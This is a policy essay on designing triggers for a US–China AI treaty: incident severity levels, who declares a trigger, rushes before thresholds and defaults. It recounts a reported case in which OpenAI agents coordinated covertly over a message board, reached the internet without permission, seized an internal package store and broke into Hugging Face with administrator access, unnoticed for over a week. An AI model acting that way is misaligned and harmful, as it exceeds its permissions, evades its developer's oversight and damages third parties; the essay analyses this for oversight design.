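| 1 | None | The AI gets around a safeguard but enters nobody else's systems | The developer tells its own government within 24 hours |
| 2 | Limited loss of data or service | It enters someone else's computers or accounts | Notice to the other government |
| 3 | Serious disruption, such as a hospital closed for a day | It gains administrator control there, or stays over 24 hours unnoticed by its developer | Notice, a meeting within ten days and a joint technical review |
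| 4 | Deaths, or damage above $1 billion | The developer cannot shut it down within 24 hours of trying | All of the above, and a 90-day halt in both countries to training comparable systems |

Only level 4 starts a new phase of limits. The lower levels require notification, and level 3 also requires a meeting. The draft leaves out attacks by governments because no government would report its own. The 1986 convention similarly leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons.

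The second column is there because a harmless accident can be a serious warning. OpenAI is writing severity levels for incidents and plans to include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, whether or not anyone is harmed. The treaty could borrow these categories, since companies would already be recording such incidents.

### The Hugging Face case under the draft

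The attack was probably level 2 for harm, because Hugging Face lost private data and code but the attack did not disrupt public services. It was level 3 for loss of control, because agents gained administrator access to another company's systems and OpenAI did not notice for over a week. The higher rating counts, so the two governments would have had to meet.

If the cross-border clause covered only events that "affected" the other country, it would probably not have required the United States and China to deal with each other over the July attack, the most alarming AI incident so far. One American company's agents broke into another American company, Hugging Face, and no published account shows that anyone in China lost data. The narrower clause would have applied to a much smaller incident in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics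 service, if Australia had been a party. The words "or could have" extend the clause to the July attack, because the agents had reached the open internet and Hugging Face hosts data for users all over the world. But they also make nearly every escape onto the internet reportable.

The deadline is the hardest part to get right.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Duty under the draft |
|---|---|---|
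| About 26 May | An agent had used a message board and reached the internet without permission | Tell the US government by 27 May |
| 27 June | Agents were using the board during tests and probing the network | Tell the US government by 28 June |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the internal package store | Tell the US government by 6 July |
| 20 July | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Notify China by 21 July and meet by 30 July |

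The notice to China would have been due on the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack, so it would have added almost nothing. Such a notice would matter more if a developer wanted to stay silent. A three-day deadline counted from the attack itself, on 11 July, would have expired on 14 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

The level 1 reports would have been more valuable. American officials would have had three of them before the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and could have asked why nobody had stopped the agents from communicating. This supports Paul Triolo's view that domestic reporting has to come first. But officials would have received these reports only if the staff had recognised what they saw as reportable, and in May and June the staff apparently did not see its significance. A reporting deadline that runs from when a company finds evidence can also discourage it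 from looking, so domestic law would have to require monitoring as well.

The draft would have made the most difference by bringing about the meeting, which would have taken place by 30 July, more than seven weeks before the first session of the actual dialogue. Officials would have been working with incomplete facts, because the full accounts did not appear until 26 August. The draft should let members raise the rating later, as happened with Fukushima, and make the stronger duties apply from that point. The joint review could follow METR's proposals to let independent investigators run the models involved and examine their training data, though neither government is likely to give the other's experts that much access.

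The draft would not have halted any training in July. People who regard the attack as the last clear warning will think the threshold for limits is too high. They could move the 90-day halt down to level 3, but then a mistake in one American company's tests would have stopped comparable training across the United States and China. It is hard to imagine the present US government signing such an agreement.

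### Why notice and limits need separate thresholds

A lower threshold for limits would also give governments a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a government loses C if it reports an incident, and C plus a penalty P if it conceals the incident and the other side finds out. If q is the chance of being found out, reporting is better only when q is greater than C/(C + P). Suppose the penalty is 9 units. If reporting leads only to a mandatory meeting, at a loss of 1 unit, it is the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. If reporting starts a halt, at a loss of 40 units, that chance must exceed about 82%.

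The Hugging Face attack was fairly likely to be discovered because its victim announced it publicly. An incident inside a developer's own network, like the takeover of OpenAI's package store in late June, might never come out. So the incidents that give the earliest warning are also the easiest to conceal, and reporting them should bring the fewest consequences for whoever reports them. The incidents that trigger limits should be ones a government could hardly hide, such as deaths or a long failure of public services.

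The draft halts training in both countries, regardless of whose AI caused the incident. If the limits applied only to the country responsible, its rival would gain from every accident, and that country would have even more reason not to report one. The country not at fault will resent the halt, and may refuse to sign unless it believes that its own companies could just as easily cause the next accident. American and Chinese officials would each have to admit this about their own industry, and neither has done so yet.

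## Deciding who declares that a trigger has fired

The draft incident trigger has four levels of severity but does not name anyone to rate an incident. American and Chinese officials could rate the same break-in differently. Most triggers other than fixed dates have this problem, and drafters can solve it in at least five ways.

### Five ways to decide

| Who declares | Who could block it | Who could abuse it |
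|---|---|---|
| Any one state | Nobody | A state that wants to slow its rival |
| The main powers by consensus | Any one of them | Any one of them, by selling its consent for concessions |
| A majority of members | Half of the members | A coalition that wants to bind the others |
| A standing expert body | Whoever appoints, pays or informs the experts | The experts, or a government that influences them |
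| An automatic rule | Whoever controls the measurement | Whoever controls the measurement |

If the United States and China are the only members, a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement over whether a trigger has fired, because the vote would be tied. In a larger agreement, both countries would probably insist on a veto.

Under an automatic rule, the next phase begins without a vote. For example, limits could start as soon as a sealed meter records a training run above 10^27 FLOP. Governments would still have to decide beforehand who certifies the meter and what happens if it breaks. Automatic rules work for things that instruments can measure, but not for questions such as whether a developer has lost control of its agents.

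### What each rule catches and misses

Suppose, for illustration, that each government recognises a serious event 70% of the time and mistakes a harmless event for a serious one 10% of the time. Suppose also, for now, that each government judges independently and honestly.

| Rule | Serious events declared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides | 70% | 10% |
| Both states must agree | 0.7² = 49% | 0.1² = 1% |
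| Either state is enough | 1 − 0.3² = 91% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Two of three judges | 78% | 2.8% |
| Three of five judges | 84% | 0.9% |

Requiring consensus produces fewer false alarms than letting either state declare that a trigger has fired, but it misses more serious events. If the governments considered 100 incidents, ten of them serious, consensus would catch about five of the ten and produce one false alarm. Letting either state declare would catch about nine but produce 17 false alarms, so roughly two in three declarations would be wrong.

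Compared with consensus, the second rule catches 4.2 more serious events and adds 16.2 false alarms, so it is better only if missing a serious event does at least 3.9 times as much harm as a false alarm. That assumption is easy to accept if a declaration leads only to a meeting, but people who doubt that AI is very dangerous would dispute it if a declaration halts training for 90 days.

Wrongly declaring that a loosening trigger has fired would relax limits on AI that is still dangerous. Governments that fear AI should therefore want either state to be able to start a limit alone, but both to have to agree before ending one.

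### When judgements are shared or dishonest

Assuming that the two states judge independently is optimistic, because American and Chinese officials might both depend on the same report from the developer, and a misleading report would fool both. If their judgements always matched, each rule would catch 70% of serious events with 10% false alarms, the same as one state alone.

If their judgements match automatically in half of all cases and are independent in the rest, consensus catches 59.5% of serious events with a 5.5% false alarm rate, and letting either state declare catches 80.5% with a 14.5% rate. The panel of five also loses much of its advantage, catching 77% with a 5.4% rate. Giving judges separate sources of information may therefore help more than adding judges.

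Dishonest voting is a worse problem. A government that always votes no can block every declaration under a consensus rule, and one that always votes yes can have every incident declared serious if either state can declare alone. If the two states are rivals, the most likely case may be that the leading country always opposes a halt and the other always demands one. The outcome would then depend only on the voting rule, not on what had happened.

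A neutral third judge would help. If the two governments always cast opposite votes, the third judge's vote decides the outcome, with the original rates of 70% and 10%. The result isn't very accurate, but it at least depends on whether the event happened. It would be hard to find a judge whom both governments trust and neither can pressure.

### Who decides in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues use several of these rules in one treaty. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus. A technical body can propose changes to definitions and safeguards, but either country can veto them. Other members may recommend amendments, which take effect only if the council agrees.

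| Decision | Who makes it | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty | The council | Nothing changes |
| Tighten a compute threshold urgently | The head of the technical body | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site | The run does not start |
| Inspect a suspected site | The council | There is no inspection |
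| Find that a country broke the rules | The council | Presumably there is no finding |
| Use sabotage or force against a suspected superintelligence project | Any one state | That state may act |

The rule for approving training runs suits governments that fear AI, because a disagreement stops the run. The rule for inspections works against them, because China could veto a visit to a hidden Chinese data centre that American intelligence had found, and the United States could veto a visit to one of its own sites.

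Scher and colleagues base their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection needs no vote of approval and goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. A two-member AI council could use a similar rule, letting inspections proceed unless both members objected. Either country might then demand inspections to harass the other, although the draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

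The last row of the table is the most worrying because the treaty's most serious decision has the rule most prone to false alarms. A state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may attack it as a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council could presumably block a finding against itself.

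Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that written conditions make misuse less likely. They also set deadlines of 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before they attack. But a state has little reason to wait if its rival can veto the ruling.

The draft's appendix lists six stages but gives nobody the job of declaring a stage complete, so a government that wanted to stay in Stage Two could deny that that stage had ended.

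### Whether safety institutes could decide

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would have a network of AI safety institutes declare that a trigger has fired. The institutes would also revise the treaty's compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act provides some precedent for this, since it leaves revisions of its own threshold to the EU AI Office. But the treaty proposal includes no voting rule for cases where the institutes disagree.

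It also assumes that the institutes have access to models, a mandate to judge them and enough independence for others to believe the results. In late 2026, the American institute has considerable access. By May, all five major American developers had agreed to let it test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The institute, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations. It said that developers often provide models with reduced or no safeguards, and that it can test in classified settings.

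Its mandate is much weaker. The agreements are voluntary, and in May CAISI had no permanent basis in law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have a legal duty to listen to it. It played only a marginal part in the administration's decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay GPT-5.6. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

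The institute's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office after a recent request. By then the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still had no permanent leader. China would have good reason to treat the center's findings as the American government's opinion.

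Britain's institute is in a stronger position. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff, and that OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several weaknesses in their models. But it has no direct regulatory powers either. Whichever body China chose for the network would probably answer to the Chinese government too.

A vote among such institutes would be much like a vote among governments, with the same temptation to be dishonest. The institutes could still supply evidence for a declaration. For them to make the declaration themselves, a treaty would have to give them legal authority, protect their leaders from dismissal and guarantee them access to foreign models.

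### How WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency

Even an expert body with a clear legal mandate may hesitate. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", with advice from a committee of outside experts. The country where the outbreak began presents evidence but has no veto.

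The committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Wuhan announced new containment measures that day, and the Director-General, Tedros Ghebreyesus, asked the members to meet again on the 23rd. Chinese officials then reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The members knew that the virus was spreading from person to person, but several still thought it too early to declare one "given its restrictive and binary nature", according to WHO (2020). They suggested an intermediate level of alert. Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that Tedros called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

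The committee met again on 30 January. China now had 170 deaths and 7,711 confirmed cases, almost fourteen times as many cases as a week earlier, though wider testing may explain part of the increase. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them, and the virus had spread between people in three of those countries. This time the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared the emergency.

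This delay did not require a government veto. Tedros could have declared the emergency on 23 January without the committee's agreement, but an official who does that takes the blame if the alarm is false. The only options were to declare an emergency or not, so when the committee divided, no emergency was declared. WHO also depended on Chinese officials for most of its information, much as an AI panel would depend on the developer and its government.

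The declaration obliged states to do very little. It came with non-binding temporary recommendations to find cases early, isolate patients and trace their contacts. The committee advised against restricting travel or trade, but the United States announced entry restrictions the next day. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) also reminded countries of two legal duties they had under the regulations, regardless of the declaration. They had to share information with WHO, and any country that significantly disrupted international traffic, for instance by refusing entry to travellers, had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

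Members hesitated even though the legal consequences were this light, perhaps because they expected governments to impose travel bans anyway. A panel whose declaration would halt AI training in two countries would have a much stronger reason to wait for more evidence.

WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024. The amended text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), adds a "pandemic emergency", a more serious kind of international emergency for diseases that have spread widely or are very likely to. The 2020 committee had instead asked for a lower level of alert. The Director-General still decides whether to declare an emergency. The resolution, WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, asks the organisation to develop a risk assessment approach to guide these decisions and sets up a committee of member states on implementation. The United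 States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they don't bind it.

An intermediate level would have let the committee act on 23 January without settling the whole argument. It could also have made it easier for members to delay the full declaration past 30 January. An AI agreement with intermediate levels should therefore attach real duties to each one and set a date by which the panel must decide whether to move to a higher level.

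### Matching the rule to the consequence

A drafter can use a different rule for each consequence. In the incident trigger, either government could declare a level 3 event on its own, since the main result is a meeting and a joint review. A level 4 event needs a faster and more careful process, because declaring one halts training. At Hugging Face, the agents went from first access to administrator control in less than 13 hours, so deliberating for eight days, as WHO did, could be far too slow.

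Suppose either government can start a ten-day provisional halt in both countries by publishing its evidence. A panel of one American, one Chinese and one neutral expert then decides by majority whether to extend it to 90 days. If the panel judges honestly and independently of the governments, the 90-day halt follows 71% of serious events (0.91 × 0.784) and about 0.5% of harmless ones (0.19 × 0.028). The two national experts would probably side with their governments, leaving the decision to the neutral member.

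With ten harmless incidents a year, the governments would start about two unnecessary provisional halts, which would stop training for a total of 19 days. A dishonest government could start many more, so the agreement might allow each side only two a year. A halt also binds the country that declares it, which discourages frivolous use but might not deter a country that is behind and wants time to catch up.

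Either government could also try to stop the panel from being formed. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. To avoid this, the two governments could agree on a list of neutral experts when they sign, and draw a name by lot for each case. The current American administration would probably object most to this part, because one foreign expert could then decide whether American companies may train their models.

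## Preventing a rush to the threshold and deciding who keeps what

Governments and companies will prepare for a trigger to fire, however fairly a panel judges whether it has. *Grandfathering* means letting those who already hold a capability or asset keep it when a new rule begins. If an AI agreement allows this, each state has a reason to acquire more before the limit starts. The result could be a *rush to the threshold*, in which states speed up before a trigger fires so that they are better placed afterwards. AI would then advance fastest during the months when governments were trying to slow it down.

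### Two states and sixteen units

Suppose State A has 10 units of computing power and State B has 6. They agree that once a trigger fires, they will use no more than 16 units between them, divided in proportion to what each holds when it fires. Each unit of quota is worth 3. Either state can buy extra units for 1 each before the trigger fires, but any units above its quota will sit idle afterward.

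If B buys one unit, it holds 7 of 17, and its quota rises from 6 to about 6.6. The increase is worth about 1.8, which is more than the unit costs. A gains less from the first unit it buys because it already holds most of the total. Its quota would rise by about 0.35, worth just over 1, which is only slightly more than the unit costs.

The total quota is worth 48, and a unit costs 1. If A holds a units, B does best by holding √(48a) − a, and the same formula applies to A. When A holds 10, B's best total is about 11.9, and A's best response to that is about 12. Both stop at 12, because the best response to 12 is √(48 × 12) − 12 = 12.

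| | Holdings (A, B) | Quotas (A, B) | A's value after costs | B's value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buys | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Only A buys | 11, 6 | 10.4, 5.6 | 30.1 | 16.9 |
| Only B buys | 10, 11.9 | 7.3, 8.7 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| Both buy | 12, 12 | 8, 8 | 22 | 18 |

When both buy, they spend 8 on units they can't use. A ends up 8 worse off, and B ends up where it started, though only because of the numbers chosen here. B still has to buy, because if it stayed at 6 while A held 12, its quota would be worth only 16.

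The price of a unit affects who rushes. If export controls doubled the price B pays to 2, B's first unit would no longer be worth buying, and only A would buy. A state that can get chips cheaply therefore has less to fear from quotas based on the trigger date than one that can't.

If the quotas are instead based on what the states held at an earlier date, when they had 10 and 6 units, a new unit still costs 1 but adds nothing to either state's quota. Each state then does best to buy nothing, whatever the other does.

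The states will argue about the date instead. Suppose B has been catching up, and two years earlier A held 9 units and B held 3. Quotas based on that date would be 12 and 4, so moving the date back two years would transfer 2 units, worth 6, from B to A. B will want the latest possible date, and A will want an earlier one. Both will also have to trust old records. A past date prevents a rush only if it falls before governments began to expect a baseline, because after that they may have bought extra units in the hope that these would count.

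### How earlier treaties drew the line

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a past date as its cut-off, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the negotiations submitted a draft on 24 August 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The first governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no country could qualify by hurrying.

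*Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists the five countries that qualified: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. China was the last of the five to test a bomb, in October 1964. It had started its programme in the 1950s, after American nuclear threats, so the treaty explains little about when China tested.

To qualify, a country also had to have exploded a device. Finke notes that Israel is widely believed to have had working weapons before governments signed the treaty, but it did not qualify because it had not openly tested one. Other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion, but they may have to take a government's word for a hidden stockpile.

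The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off prevented a rush but left a lasting grievance. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but do not count as nuclear-weapon states because neither had tested before 1967, as Africa Portal (2023) explains. India, Pakistan and Israel have not signed the treaty. India called it discriminatory and tested a device in 1974. But India also feared China's bomb, so a later cut-off might not have kept it from building its own.

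The Montreal Protocol used a past baseline for industrial countries and a future one for developing countries. Industrial countries had to limit CFCs to a percentage of their level in 1986, the last full year before the signing in September 1987. Every later cut used the same baseline year, so a country could not get a larger allowance for 1993 by making more CFCs in 1988.

Unfinished factories needed a special rule. Under the text in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a country could add a new factory's output to its 1986 figure if three conditions held:

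- The country had started or ordered the factory before 16 September 1987, and its national legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The factory was complete by the end of 1990.
- The extra output did not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms a head.

The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. The requirement about legislation meant that a government could not order a factory in the last months of the talks just to raise its baseline.

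Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person could delay each limit by ten years. Their baseline would be their average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. This gave them a reason to use more CFCs before then. A country that went from 0.1 to 0.3 kilograms per person would triple its later allowance, but going above 0.3 would not increase it further.

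It is hard to tell whether any country raised its consumption for this reason. Many families in developing countries were buying their first refrigerators in those years, so consumption would probably have grown anyway. In 1997, members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the same three years as a baseline for production (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The period was nearly over by then, so producers had little time to take advantage of it.

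The clearest example of a rush came before the ban on nuclear tests. France had stopped testing in 1992, but in June 1995 President Chirac announced up to eight more tests, which would end by May 1996 so that France could sign the ban. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, the last time on 29 July. Both countries signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

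The approaching ban explains the French timetable well, but the change of president also mattered, because Chirac's predecessor had ordered the halt. French officials also wanted data for the computer simulations they would need once the ban ended testing. The evidence that China rushed is weaker. China had also tested twice in 1992 and twice in 1994, so its pace hardly changed. The ban probably affected when China stopped testing more than how quickly it tested.

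States can also disagree about whether an asset was finished in time. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the United States proposed that the naval powers scrap their unfinished battleships. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* less than three weeks earlier and insisted on keeping it, but the Americans considered it incomplete. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped, and Britain built two new ones.

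### What AI developers could keep

MIRI's draft sets a limit below what countries already have, and Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for doing so. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025.

The draft would let people keep using these models. Many developers have published their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, and nobody can recall the copies. But the draft would ban training new models on that scale and limit further training of existing ones to 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5% of the computation originally used to train DeepSeek-R1.

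A developer that expected such a treaty would want to finish its largest training run first. If it completed a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP the day before the treaty took effect, it would keep a model trained with 500 times as much computation as anyone could use afterwards. If the run were only 90% complete, the remaining 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be 500 times the limit on further training, and the developer would presumably have to stop. A day's delay could therefore prevent a developer from finishing a model, as it could have prevented a navy from finishing a battleship.

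A government could also secretly keep weights it had promised to lock away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model, so inspecting large data centres would not reveal its use.

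Scher and colleagues accepted this risk partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI has since given Astra its highest rating for cyberattack skills. A government drafting a treaty today might want stricter rules for some existing models than for DeepSeek-R1.

Companies would also keep their chips. They would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility, but they could still use the chips to run existing models. So a company that bought extra chips before the treaty would not have wasted its money, though chips become outdated within a few years. The Executive Council could limit yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, but only after the treaty took effect.

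The draft's main text requires governments to register all these clusters within 120 days, while an appendix describes a slower schedule. Inspectors would start with clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and finish within two years. Scher and colleagues admit that working in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips. They want governments to start tracking chips before the treaty begins, and those records could also serve as a past baseline.

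Researchers are much harder to divide. Scher and colleagues say that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their proposal would restrict. A government could recruit some of them before a limit began, as the United States took in German rocket engineers after the Second World War. A quota based on an earlier date would not help, because people change jobs and keep what they know.

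The draft instead proposes that officials track where these researchers work and interview some of them. One precedent is a centre that opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Developers would also be limited to approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who had made a secret discovery before the treaty would have to show it to inspectors and get it approved before using it in one of these runs.

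States may also rush to gain a say in decisions. The draft's Executive Council could later admit other states with leverage over AI development, which gives those states a reason to acquire it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, and fills ten more seats by election. No state could win a permanent seat by building data centres under that version, but India would have the same complaint as before.

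A capability threshold can create an even larger reward for being first. Suppose an agreement bans new models with a time horizon above one month as soon as one model reaches that level, but allows existing models to stay in use. The first developer to reach the threshold would trigger the ban and keep the only model of its kind. Drafters could prevent this by denying grandfathering to that model. Its developer would have to secure it and leave it unused until both governments agreed on how to use it. This would reduce but not remove the advantage of being first, because the developer would still know how to build another.

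### The rush before a limit ends

A rush can also happen before limits loosen. As Finke points out, companies that expect an agreement to expire could use the remaining time to prepare.

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP is about to lapse, and one company has 100,000 H100s running existing models for customers. Once the cap ends, the company could switch those chips to training and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 23 days at half their peak speed. A rival that waited until then to start building a data centre would need about four months for construction alone, even if it matched the fastest project Finke mentions. So the rival has to build early too, and each company's preparations give the others a reason to prepare.

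Members could forbid some of these preparations, but a data centre built for customers looks much like one built for the day the cap ends. Finke's plan to raise the cap in small steps would help more. If the cap rose only to 10^25 FLOP, a company with 10,000 chips could reach it in the same 23 days, so owning 100,000 would be less of an advantage.

Basing the end of the limit on progress in safety research would also make the date harder to predict, so companies would have less reason to build up for a particular month. They might still prepare if they expected the condition to be met soon, and they would have a stronger motive to influence the experts who judge whether it has been met.

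### Comparing the remedies

Drafters can change the date that counts, stop purchases before it arrives, or reduce how much depends on it.

| Remedy | Effect in the two-state example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past baseline | Neither state gains by buying | Disputes over the date and old records |
| Secret future date | Both states buy at once | Leaks, and a faster rush |
| Date drawn by lot from the past and future | Neither buys if new units have a 50% chance of counting | Quotas depend on luck |
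| Interim freeze | Holdings stay at 10 and 6 | Cheating, and unfairness to whoever was growing faster |
| Gradual steps | Neither buys if only a quarter of the quota is at stake | The incentive returns if later steps count new holdings |

Keeping the date secret can make a rush worse. If the states know that the date lies in the future but not when, either might buy immediately in case it is tomorrow. The government officials who chose the date could also tell companies in their own countries.

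A lottery works better if some of the possible dates have already passed. For example, the parties could wait until the trigger fires, then draw a month at random from the 12 before signing and the 12 after. A unit bought just after signing would have a 50% chance of counting. B's expected gain from its first unit would then be about 0.9, less than the unit's price. But if quota were worth 6 a unit instead of 3, B would buy anyway. Governments might also hesitate to let a lottery decide something so valuable.

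An interim freeze stops chip purchases while negotiators settle the quotas. Governments can verify it more easily than a freeze on training because they can compare sales records. It may not last if talks drag on, however. France, for example, resumed nuclear testing after a three-year pause.

A freeze can also shift competition to whatever it doesn't cover. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Both then put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. If governments froze only chips, companies would probably spend more on better algorithms and hire more researchers. Freezing everything would prevent this, but such a freeze would be close to the full treaty governments were still negotiating.

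With gradual steps, less depends on any one date. If only 4 of the 16 units depended on holdings at the first step, B's first extra unit would be worth less than 0.5, and neither state would buy. But if holdings counted again at every later step, a state could benefit several times from each purchase. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by measuring every cut against the same year.

The best approach for chips is probably a baseline date in the past, with a freeze on large purchases from the start of the talks. An agreement could count unfinished data centres under conditions like those in the Montreal Protocol, for instance only if their owners had signed contracts before the talks began and had the centres running within a year. A past date works less well for models and research, because no one can undo what developers have learned. Drafters would have to restrict how developers may use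 models finished after the baseline date.

### Whether a freeze favours the leader

A freeze favours whichever state would otherwise have lost ground. Suppose state A has 10 units of computing power and state B has 6. If A's computing power grew 20% a year and B's grew 50%, they would have 14.4 and 13.5 units after two years, so a freeze at the starting levels would stop B from nearly catching up. If A's grew 40% a year and B's only 10%, they would have about 19.6 and 7.3 units. A freeze would then protect B, whose share of the total would otherwise fall from 37.5% to about 27%.

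The American and Chinese governments could disagree about which case describes them. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China accepts the deal partly because it is losing the race. Chinese leaders who expect their own chip industry to catch up would be more likely to see a freeze as a trap. American chip controls slow China's purchases, but they also give China a reason to refuse quotas based on what it has been able to buy so far.

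MIRI's draft is less favourable to the leading country than a simple freeze would be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American technological lead, since American and Chinese companies would face the same cap on new training. Chip sales between members would be approved by default, which would largely reverse current American policy towards China, but either country could block sales of chip-making equipment. American companies would also keep their stronger existing models, and the draft gives other members no right to use them.

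A state that is behind could respond by finishing what it wanted to do before signing, as France and China did with their nuclear tests, or by staying out, as India did. It could also ask for quotas based on population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if B were China, it would get about 13 of the 16 units instead of 6.

Alternatively, a country could accept a smaller share in exchange for concessions. In 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American and British levels. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan came to resent the ratio, and the bargain lasted until 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave.

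China might also ask for a grace period like the one in the Montreal Protocol. An agreement could, for example, let Chinese companies train one model with as much computation as the largest American one, under inspection and within two years. This would address the complaint of unfairness, but it would add another very capable model just after the parties had agreed there were too many. People who fear superintelligence would rather level down, by having American companies lock away their most capable models. In the two-state example, levelling down to 6 units each would mean A lost 4 units, worth 12, so A would agree only if it thought the danger outweighed that loss.

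## Providing for a trigger that never fires

A government that expects to do badly in the next phase can try to block it without breaking the agreement. It can dispute the evidence, stay away from meetings or refuse to accept that the condition holds. Drafters therefore need to choose a *default outcome*, which is what happens if a trigger never fires. If they don't, delay will favour whoever prefers the existing rules.

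### Four ways a trigger can fail

The simplest failure is that the condition is never met. For example, researchers might never learn to align a superintelligence, or verification might never be ready because nobody pays to develop it before there is a limit to verify.

The parties may also fail to acknowledge in time that a condition has been met, as the AI Futures Project fears could happen with its Automated Coder milestone. A government that planned to wait for the milestone might also change its mind.

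Parties can also rewrite a condition when it is close to being met, or the forum that should act on it may stop working. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a joint commission to settle disputes. Russia called off the commission's session in November 2022, when the treaty still had more than three years to run. A trigger that needed the commission's approval could not have fired from then on.

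| Failure | Provision that could help |
|---|---|
| Nobody meets the condition | A date after which another rule applies |
| The parties dispute whether it holds | A rule that treats it as met unless they agree otherwise |
| The parties rewrite it | A delay before any weaker version takes effect |
| The forum stops meeting | A rule that works without a meeting |

### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

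Anthropic rewrote a condition of this kind in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training of more powerful models, whether or not its competitors did the same. Version 3.0 no longer contains that pledge, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

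The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for restructuring the policy was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the models were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

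Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act too, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

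Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also promises risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

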